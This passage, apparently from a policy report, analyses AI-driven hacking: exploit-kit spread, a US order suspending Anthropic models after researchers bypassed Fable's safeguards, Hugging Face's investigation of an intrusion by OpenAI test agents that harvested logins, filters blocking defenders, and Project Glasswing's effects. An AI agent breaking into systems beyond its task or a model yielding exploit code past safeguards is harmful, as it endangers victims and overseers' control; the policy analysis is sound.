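Attacks have continued despite the fixes. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, November 2026) describes a criminal operation that buys online advertisements to lead people to pages carrying Coruna and other kits. Between May and November it used more than 480 web domains and targeted over 47 countries. Its software checks each visitor's iOS version and picks the kit that fits.

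One of those kits, DarkSword, spread faster than Coruna. Google disclosed it on 18 March 2026, after seeing several surveillance companies and suspected state groups use it since November. Within a week, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026), somebody had put a newer version on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where criminals could copy and adapt it. Criminals seeking logins or cryptocurrency now account for three-quarters of the iPhone infections iVerify detects.

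On 16 November attackers also inserted code that tried to load Coruna or DarkSword into the websites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, through a website-testing tool they shared. International Business Times Australia's *Hackers Hijack Zoom, CNN and HSBC Websites in Crypto Theft Scheme* reports that it was unclear whether the code had compromised any phones. In December WhatsApp said it would require iPhone users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026).

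### How far a leaked model would be like a leaked exploit

| | EternalBlue | Cobalt Strike | Coruna | Leaked model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to mass use | 28 days from publication | Years | About 10 months from first sighting | Unknown |
| What a user needs | An ordinary computer | Some skill and a server | A website and visitors | Costly chips, attack software and some skill |
| What blunts it | One fix, once installed | Taking down servers | A set of fixes, once installed | No single fix |
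| What its maker could still do | Perhaps warn Microsoft | Find and report copies in use | Nothing known | Warn defenders |

The biggest difference is that a model can keep looking for new flaws, whereas an exploit like EternalBlue stops working once every Windows machine has Microsoft's fix. GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox's security fixes into working exploits.

Suppose owners fix a tenth of the machines still open to a given flaw each month. After *t* months an exploit for that flaw works on 0.9*ᵗ* of the machines it worked on at first, which is 28 per cent after a year and 8 per cent after two. Now suppose a model finds one new flaw of the same size every month. After *t* months its exploits together have the reach of

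1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9*ᵗ*⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9*ᵗ*)

fresh ones. That is about 7 after a year, and it levels off at 10 instead of falling to nothing.

These are openings rather than victims, because one neglected machine may have all the flaws at once. The model changes little for that machine's owner, since a single old exploit is enough to get in. Careful owners lose the most. In 2017, installing Microsoft's updates kept them safe, but updates don't protect anyone against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

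The calculation probably exaggerates the difference, however. It assumes that the model never runs out of flaws to find, but the makers of the software can run the same model and fix what it finds, which nobody could do with the NSA's exploits while they were secret. Attackers can also update exploit kits after the original flaws are patched. Google warned that the groups holding Coruna had acquired techniques they could reuse with newly found flaws, and the advertising operation's kits include one intended for phones already patched against DarkSword. Roshan and Stein found part of that kit missing from the leaked code, so it is uncertain how well it works. People were updating stolen tools before they had strong models, and a model mainly makes this cheaper and quicker.

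The strongest reason to expect a leaked model to spread more slowly than EternalBlue did is that it needs far more computing power. A gang could run EternalBlue on a cheap laptop, while the largest open-weight models need a machine full of AI chips. But only the group running the model needs those chips. The exploits it produces are small files that run without them, so one well-equipped group could make exploits and sell them to many others, much as the makers of Coruna supplied people who could not have built it themselves. The cost of chips would then have little effect on how many groups use the exploits.

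The skill needed to use hacking tools is probably a weaker barrier than it looks. Cobalt Strike takes some training to use, which slowed criminals but didn't stop them. Programs such as Artex now do some of the work that used to require training.

The approach used in the Cobalt Strike takedowns would only partly work against copied AI models. A model running on a private machine may not be visible from the internet, in which case police could not find it by scanning. They could still look for the control panels and servers that attackers connect to it, and the number of Artex consoles that researchers found open to the internet suggests that many attackers are careless about hiding them.

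Almost all of the problem of slow patching would remain with AI hacking tools, since it had nothing to do with who made the earlier tools. The NHS had 59 days to install one free fix and a warning that it was important, and many of its organisations still didn't install it. A model that finds dozens of flaws would give the same staff many more fixes to install, with less time for each.

Owners of old equipment also can't count on emergency fixes like those from Microsoft and Apple. Both companies had already written the fixes for newer products and had only a few flaws to deal with. Fixing hundreds would be harder for them, and a maker that has gone out of business can't fix any.

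The size of the damage is the least useful part of the record. WannaCry spread by itself but stopped within a day because its author had left a kill switch in it, so the damage it did reflects its own design as much as EternalBlue's power. The three cases are also famous because they went badly. A leaked tool that nobody managed to use would have left hardly any record, so an average of these cases would probably overstate the harm from a typical leak.

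## What happens to lawful users when a vendor's model is withdrawn or refuses them?

Lawful users can lose a vendor's model overnight, or keep their access but have the vendor's filters block the work they most need to do. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. The next month, filters on closed models stopped Hugging Face's staff from analysing an attack on their own company. Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models. Hugging Face could run a model itself, which many organisations can't do.

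### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of approved partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

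The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign person to use either model, including customers abroad, foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

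David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the Amazon finding made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow trick. It later reported that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

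On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. The exemption covered only Mythos, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable, the public model, returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos, the model meant for defence, to its other partners, including those abroad.

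Fable also came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter stops a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

### What customers lost

Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their production systems were interrupted mid-task. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that some companies' software switches automatically to a vendor's newest model. This may explain how anyone became dependent so quickly.

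Buying through a big cloud company did not protect customers, because the order bound Anthropic, and the cloud companies had no other source for its models. Customers could switch to Opus, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to check first whether their promises to clients, their own testing rules or their industry's regulations allowed the change. A bank that has approved one model for reviewing code, for example, can't always switch to another immediately.

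Woodward and Rogoyski say that customers usually had no contractual remedy, and that companies' plans for supplier problems had not anticipated this situation. Those plans cover a supplier that fails, but here the law required the supplier to stop, and it could not fix the problem. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the order a week later.

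The interruption was short, lasting 18 days until the controls were lifted, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Losing a model that customers had relied on for a year would be much harder for them, and nobody has yet had to go through that.

Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to reverse the order, according to Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They wrote that it had taken the best models away from defenders, but also that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The later claims weaken the first, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders didn't lose much. The letter is more convincing as an argument that the order hurt defenders somewhat while barely hindering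 attackers.

### Why the legal step was new

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security, the department had used this power fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. But Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

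Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second concerns items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for an order that applied to every foreign person, including those in allied countries.

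It is also doubtful that using a model counts as receiving an export. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if somebody releases the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or the code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's computers was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such use under export control, which suggests the House thought the department lacked the power to control it.

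Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government reply, that access amounts to handing the model over because people can distil a model by questioning it. It points out that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing the program as a release. That comparison may understate the government's case, since Anthropic has described distillers collecting millions of Claude's answers. But the government's argument would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreign customer.

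Rozenshtein sees more merit in the government's case. He thinks the law could arguably treat some of a model's answers as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build an attack tool. To justify a ban on all use, the department would then have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, a point the two sides disputed.

### How other countries reacted

Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying out. President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear like this.

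In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any ally. The facts mostly support him, since American customers lost the models too and the stated concern was one weakness in the safeguards. But the exemption of 26 June did favour US organisations, and a hospital that loses its model is just as badly off whether or not anyone targeted it.

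The order probably strengthened plans that governments already had. The European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen its own chip, cloud and AI industries earlier in June, and Canada published a national AI strategy with similar aims at about the time of the order. Customers were also already switching vendors. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese companies made the four most-used models in the week of the order on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. That ranking covers only one service, and much of the use it counts must have come before Anthropic switched off Fable on Friday evening.

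After the order, more American firms also began to discuss open-weight models, Fortune (2026) reported in July. The most capable were Chinese, so a Western company that chose one risked damage to its reputation and a possible US government ban. Nobody can switch off a copy of an open model that someone has already downloaded, and in that sense CEPA, a Washington think tank, is right to argue that no country can suddenly ban the use of one. But a government can forbid its own companies to use the model, or stop websites from offering it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July the US was said to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and they advise organisations to keep lawfully obtained weights on their own machines.

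### How Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

Hugging Face's staff didn't know whose agents had broken in when they began to investigate. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI didn't realise that its own test models were responsible until 20 July, while it was trying to cancel some stolen Hugging Face logins it had found. By then Hugging Face had cancelled the logins and published an account of the attack.

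Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an agent that got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. The agent then collected logins and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The investigators wanted AI to turn this log into a timeline, work out which logins the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

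The investigators first tried frontier models through the vendors' services, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the filters blocked the work. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. None of the attack data, including the logins in it, left the company's systems.

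Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that they used a compressed version of GLM-5.2. By reproducing the attacker's way of encoding data, they recovered about four times as many leaked secrets as a first automated scan found. This mattered because a company can't cancel a stolen password it doesn't know about. The comparison is with the first scan, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better than Claude.

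Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, to lower the chance of missing a harmful one. But Hugging Face's requests contained real attack code, as an attacker's might, so a slightly more lenient filter would probably have blocked them too. To let them through, Anthropic would have needed to know who was asking and why. The stricter filter that it added to Fable after the June order may have made things worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Opus also blocked the work.

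Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that Sacks cited the case as proof that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. A month earlier, Sacks had defended an order that punished Anthropic for limiting Fable too little. The order concerned exploit code that, according to Anthropic, Kimi could also write. Vendors are getting complaints that they limit their models too much and that they limit them too little, and a filter that can't identify its users will always give someone grounds to complain.

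Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and told Forlini that closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack. His company's business is hosting open models, so he gains if people agree. But his practical point holds, because investigators may lose the tool altogether if a vendor's system flags their account during an emergency.

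### What defenders take on

Few victims could have done what Hugging Face did. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, the switch delayed Hugging Face's response even though its business is hosting open-weight models. The largest models also need a lot of equipment. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, several times the minimum needed just to hold its weights. A smaller organisation would have to rent a model from a hosting company, which could also refuse its requests or receive a government order.

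Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, co-wrote a review of the incident, and the team that handled it checked the review. He advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one, and he doesn't think an arrangement for asking a vendor to relax its filters is a substitute. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, and a vendor that checks applicants carefully might take longer to approve one.

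Defenders who run their own model also have to protect it. Forlini reports that in July the security company Sysdig found ransomware that searches company networks for trained AI models. These models make good targets because they are expensive to train and their owners may not have back-ups. Someone who downloaded a public model unchanged can download it again, but a company that has trained its copy on years of its own incidents could lose that work. An attacker could also plant misleading instructions in the logs that an investigator's model reads, and no vendor would be watching for such tricks.

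Checking the output takes the most judgement. The log from Hugging Face contained the attacking agent's own reasoning and fragments of test code that looked like hidden malware. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell the test code from real malware. If a model misread 1 per cent of 17,000 events, 170 entries in the timeline would be wrong, and the staff wouldn't know which. A closed model would make mistakes too, but a vendor's customer can report them and expect a better version. Hugging Face had to rely on its own staff and the outside specialists it hired.

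Users of open-weight models also have to handle updates themselves. The model a company tested in July will still work in December, which is the reason to have it, but by then it may be well behind what attackers are using. Replacing it means choosing, testing and securing another one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists local control and resilience among the benefits of open weights, and the exclusion of users through price or eligibility among the costs of controlled access. For a small organisation, the staff time may outweigh the benefits of running its own model except when its vendor cuts it off.

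### How much revocable access matters

Woodward and Rogoyski think that dependence on foreign models has become a national security risk. They argue that defenders increasingly need frontier models, but that vendors' home countries can withdraw them within days, while attackers can still get similar abilities from open-weight models or through false accounts.

They cite two pieces of evidence that defenders gain from AI. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the maintainers were able to fix it before anyone exploited it. IBM also found that organisations making heavy use of AI and automation in security save more than $2 million per breach on average, though this may be partly because companies able to buy such tools tend to be better run in other ways.

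Most countries can't escape the dependence by building their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such work, and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Smaller countries can afford the tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars needed for their own computers to run open-weight or licensed models. One comparison is with satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo because the United States, though an ally, might deny it the GPS signal in a crisis.

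They answer the objection that June was a one-off by arguing that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried out. There is some support for this, because on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. They answer the objection that software controls always fail by arguing that the controls fail slowly, and that a country shut out for months suffers in the meantime. They admit to generalising from a single case.

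They largely accept the most serious objection, which is that basic security matters more. They call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate" because most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary failings. They think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today from a pound spent on the basic security of its critical systems than from a pound spent on training a model. They cite no break-in that the June withdrawal made possible. Hugging Face's repairs were also mostly ordinary. It closed the two weaknesses, replaced the stolen logins, tightened the controls on its internal systems, and arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

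The same case also weakens the argument that defenders need frontier models. Epoch AI judged in July that open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, were still worse at hacking than the strongest closed models, yet GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct an attack by two of OpenAI's strongest models. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which fixes to install first don't need the newest model. They worry that a lasting gap between attackers' and defenders' models would add to the advantages attackers already have. In their view, an older model that a country runs itself is therefore a minimum and doesn't put the country level with its attackers.

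## Does early access for chosen defenders leave the others less safe?

Some defenders never had the strongest model, because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a chosen group in April 2026. The chosen firms then published and fixed many more flaws in their products than firms without the model did. The firms left out were probably no less safe than before, but they fell behind. That gap matters more now that attackers can download a model that builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

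### Who got the model

The programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

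The partners were to use the model to defend their own code and open-source code. Anthropic chose them because many other organisations run their software and benefit when they install the partners' fixes. The programme does not help those organisations if a flaw is in a product whose maker had no access.

Chinese and Russian firms could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent security researchers got no access either. Other organisations were eligible but had to wait. In the spring no European government had the model, The Next Web reported, and the White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to add about 70 organisations. Sandro Gozi, a French member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not depend on private companies to understand its own weaknesses, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out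 of its most advanced cyber AI model*. A wider release would have narrowed this gap but, as Commey points out, would also have made attackers more capable.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, lists NATO, Samsung, the payments network Swift and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those given access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order had cut off ENISA by 19 June, while Cisco kept its access. In October Anthropic opened a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

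### How Mosk compared the firms

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to measure what the early access achieved. Published software flaws usually get a number in an international register, the CVE list, which gives the date, the product and often the finder. Two catalogues, from CISA and the security company VulnCheck, record which of these flaws attackers have used. Mosk took all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database, and matched each flaw to the firm whose product it affects.

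Mosk counted 13 firms as having access, the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. They suit the comparison because they could not get the model at any point and make similar products, such as operating systems, phones and network equipment. Mosk also tried adding Russian firms, but few of them publish flaws in the register. The nine he could use contributed only ten flaws, so the study shows almost nothing about Russia.

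For each firm *i* and month *t*, from October 2025 to September 2026, he fitted

log(1 + *Nᵢₜ*) = *αᵢ* + *δₜ* + *βDᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*.

*N* is the number of flaws published that month in the firm's products. *α* is the firm's usual level, *δ* is whatever affected all firms that month, and *ε* is the remainder. *D* is 1 once the firm has access and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms'.

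Each firm has its own *α*, so it doesn't matter that a Glasswing firm publishes far more flaws than a typical Chinese one. The method does assume that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme. Two checks give this some support. The groups did not clearly diverge before March, when the partners were already trying the model, and a test with a false launch date one year earlier shows no effect. China also didn't seem to be holding flaws back, since published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 per month before the launch to 193 per month after it.

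The weak point is that Anthropic chose the firms, and it picked some of the world's biggest software makers, which might have searched their code harder in 2026 anyway. They could also use Anthropic's public models, which the Chinese firms couldn't. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and when Mosk allowed for a separate effect from that month on, his estimate of the extra growth due to Mythos fell from about 120 to about 63 per cent. That correction may be too large, because the separate effect also covers March, when the partners already had Mythos.

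### What the firms found

The estimate of *β* was 0.784, so the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms' (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published 29.2 flaws a month, so the estimate implies about 36 more a month, from (29.2 + 1) × 1.19.

| Measure for Glasswing firms | Against 267 Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
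|---|---|---|
| Flaws published per firm per month | From 29, up about 36 | From 29, up about 12 |
| High-impact flaws per firm per month | From 14.5, up about 23 | Not estimated |
| Share exploited within one month | From 1.4%, down 0.9 points | From 1.6%, down 0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | From 1.7%, down 0.8 points (could be chance) | From 1.9%, down 1.2 points |
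| Share already exploited when published | From 1.2%, down about 70% | From 1.4%, down about 60% |

The number of high-impact flaws, those that can do the most damage, rose by about 150 per cent, and the number that an attacker can use over the internet without a login roughly doubled. The median time between reserving a register number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the increase didn't come from the firms clearing out old reports.

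The gains were very uneven. Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September, while the Linux Foundation stayed at about nine. The plain average per firm rose from 29 to 116, much more than 36, because a few very large firms dominate it. Mosk's main method instead gives each firm's percentage growth equal weight.

The firms' own use of the model accounts for only part of the rise. Flaws found by firms' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54, although independent researchers had no access to Mythos. Some of these reports may have come from Anthropic, which was itself scanning other people's software. Others probably came from people using public AI tools.

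Higher spending on the search may also explain part of the increase. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argues that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws, and that Glasswing sharply increased spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is a hard test because it is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. But if Epoch AI is right, an excluded firm could find many of the flaws it missed by spending more on a weaker model.

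### The smaller gain against other large firms

Chinese firms are an extreme comparison, because they could use none of the leading American models. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. Against these firms the gain was about 40 per cent, a third of the gain against the Chinese firms. It was statistically significant at the usual threshold in only one of his two tests.

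This is probably a better guide to what a large Western firm missed by being outside the programme, but it covers only April and May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The gain against Chinese firms was also smaller in those first months.

At least two of the 26 already had the model. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with it, and Retail Banker International reports that Bank of America had been testing it from the start. Neither company publishes many flaws, so they can hardly have changed the 40 per cent estimate. But Anthropic has not named the other early organisations, and if more of the 26 were among them, the estimate is too low.

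By summer the increase had spread well beyond the original group. Oracle published about 28 flaws a month before the launch and 719 a month from June to September. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws from 21 large organisations in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos. This count includes several Glasswing firms as well as Oracle and Adobe.

### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

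Published fixes also give attackers hints, and owners may leave even critical systems unpatched for months or years, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026). Releasing many fixes at once could therefore harm people who are slow to install them, wherever they are.

Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the extra flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share of zero-days fell by about 70 per cent.

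These declines are weaker evidence about attackers than they seem. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7 per cent, within three months. If the firms publish two-thirds more, about 630, and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.0 per cent, but the firms' customers face as many attacks as before. Mosk found roughly this pattern, with no measurable change in the number of exploited flaws. Firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody has noticed an attack, whereas a model reading code mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting. Adding many unexploited flaws to the total lowers the exploited share.

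Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The comparison with Chinese firms also rests on few cases, since attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products within three months of publication, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, too late to be included in a one-month or three-month count.

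The counts also offer a weak test of whether attackers moved on to the firms left out. If they had, the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms should have fallen relative to the 26 others. It didn't measurably fall, but the numbers are so small that a drop of half could have gone unnoticed.

The number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 firms, in line with the rise in disclosures. Researchers write much of this code as a demonstration, and attackers had not used more of it by the autumn. But it remains available to anyone who later wants to attack an unpatched machine.

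### Whether repair kept up

The chosen firms did not repair flaws more slowly. Mosk measured repair times using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers. His figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Organisations that package Linux for users had no access to the model, but they still passed on fixes for Glasswing flaws in a median of one day.

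However, he could observe only published flaws. Anthropic said in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, far more than the roughly 470 a month implied by 36 extra disclosures at each of 13 firms. Many of the rest were probably waiting for a fix. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some asked it to slow down. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw, so it was still early, but the backlog could be large even though the published flaws moved quickly.

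Quick fixes may also be incomplete. In August, researchers at the password company 1Password found that 49.3 per cent of the AI-written fixes they tested left open at least one existing way in, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. They didn't test the Glasswing firms' fixes, but Anthropic says many partners use Mythos to write theirs. Mosk's records don't show whether users installed the fixes, so his results cover what makers published and repaired, not how secure their customers are.

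### Where the outside researchers went

Large software makers pay bug bounties to outside researchers who report flaws. After April these researchers were competing with companies that could search their own code with Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. They also reported more in Chinese products, but that estimate is based on very few people.

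The effect is large in percentage terms but small in numbers. Researchers who had done more than half of their work on Glasswing code averaged 0.078 flaws a month there, so a 57 per cent drop means about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years. Across all 981 researchers, the loss is roughly 43 flaws a month. The same method gives a gain of about 28 a month for other non-Chinese firms. That is under 1 per cent of the more than 3,000 flaws a month that the register recorded in those firms' products before the launch. Mosk is right that some of the benefit spread beyond the chosen firms, but it was far too small to replace access.

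Part of the shift may have other causes. Exposed researchers' reports on Glasswing code were already declining during 2025. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy*, Google also changed its bounties in 2026 to favour complex flaws that AI still struggles with. Some researchers might have left over the pay. Newcomers more than made up for the people who left, so the Glasswing firms did not run short of outside help.

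Extra reports help an excluded firm only if somebody there can check them and fix the flaws. Google paused its bounty for flaws in its open-source software on 1 October because of a flood of automated reports, most of them invalid. Intel suspended its scheme, possibly for the same reason, and Linux maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*. A small maker with no security team is even less able to cope. If it doesn't respond, the researcher can publish the flaw, leaving the maker's customers with a publicly known weakness and no fix.

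### What would show whether the gap lasts

For most of Mosk's study, attackers had no model as strong as Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have one within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out in August and nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Mosk's data end on 28 October, and his one-month results stop with flaws published in August, so those results cover little of the period when attackers could use GLM-5.3. Whether a head start of this length is enough depends on how fast software makers fix flaws and users install the updates.

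The excluded firms can now run GLM-5.3 on their own code. If the number of published flaws in Chinese products jumps over the next year, as it did for Microsoft's and Google's products in 2026, then exclusion mainly delayed those firms. If it doesn't, the gap probably comes more from money and skilled staff than from the model, and wider access alone wouldn't close it.

Attacks are better measured by the number of zero-days than by their share of published vulnerabilities, which falls whenever a firm publishes more. If early access worked, the number should fall at the Glasswing firms relative to the others during 2027. It could not have fallen much by September, because most of the zero-days attackers were using by then dated from before April. The Glasswing firms together also have only about four a month, so even a large fall would take more than six months to detect.

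The number of flaws a firm discloses doesn't measure how many remain, since a firm that publishes few may have clean code or may not be looking. A more direct test would run one strong model, with the same budget, on current products from firms with and without early access and count the serious flaws it finds. Scans of internet-facing machines could then show how many owners had installed the fixes. Differences between the groups might still reflect which firms Anthropic picked. To rule that out, the next time applicants outnumber places, Anthropic could draw lots among equally qualified ones and compare the winners with those still waiting.

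## How can the spread of these capabilities be modelled?

Early access protects people only if defenders use a model before attackers get one that is good enough. Commey modelled this race mathematically to compare four ways of handling a dangerous AI model. A vendor can keep it behind its own service, give it to chosen defenders for a while and then publish the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with almost no restrictions. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the calculations can't establish which policy is right, but they can help identify the conditions under which withholding a model would help.

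### The wait for a substitute

Commey divides people into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies and organised gangs, can look for a substitute when a vendor turns them away. Opportunistic attackers won't make that effort but will use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many companies, public bodies and volunteers that maintain and protect software.

Commey assumes that a group still waiting for an adequate substitute it can use has the same chance of getting one in any week, however long it has waited. If its rate is *λ* a year, the probability that it is still waiting after *t* years is e^−*λt*, and its average wait is 1/*λ* years. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

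A group usually has several routes to a substitute, and it gets one as soon as the first route succeeds. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. In an invented example, a group of attackers might have a rate of 0.2 a year for theft, 0.8 for distillation and 1.0 for a rival's open release. The total is 2.0 a year, so the average wait is six months, and the group has an 86 per cent chance of a substitute within a year. Theft succeeds first 10 per cent of the time, distillation 40 per cent and the rival's release 50 per cent.

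If the vendor closes the distillation route completely, the total falls to 1.2 and the average wait lengthens to ten months. Distillation on its own would have taken 15 months on average, but closing it adds only four months to the wait because the other routes stay open. Stopping theft alone would add less than one month.

### Why the routes are not separate

The sum is correct only if closing one route leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful here. A rival may have built its model partly through distillation, as the American agencies allege six Chinese companies did. If closing the distillation route also halved the rival's rate to 0.5, the total would be 0.7 and the average wait 17 months.

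The effect could also go the other way, because a developer who can no longer distil may hire more researchers or buy more training data. If that raised the rival's rate to 1.5, the total would be 1.7 and the average wait about seven months. The same measure could lengthen the average wait by eleven months or by one, depending on how the routes affect each other, which nobody has measured.

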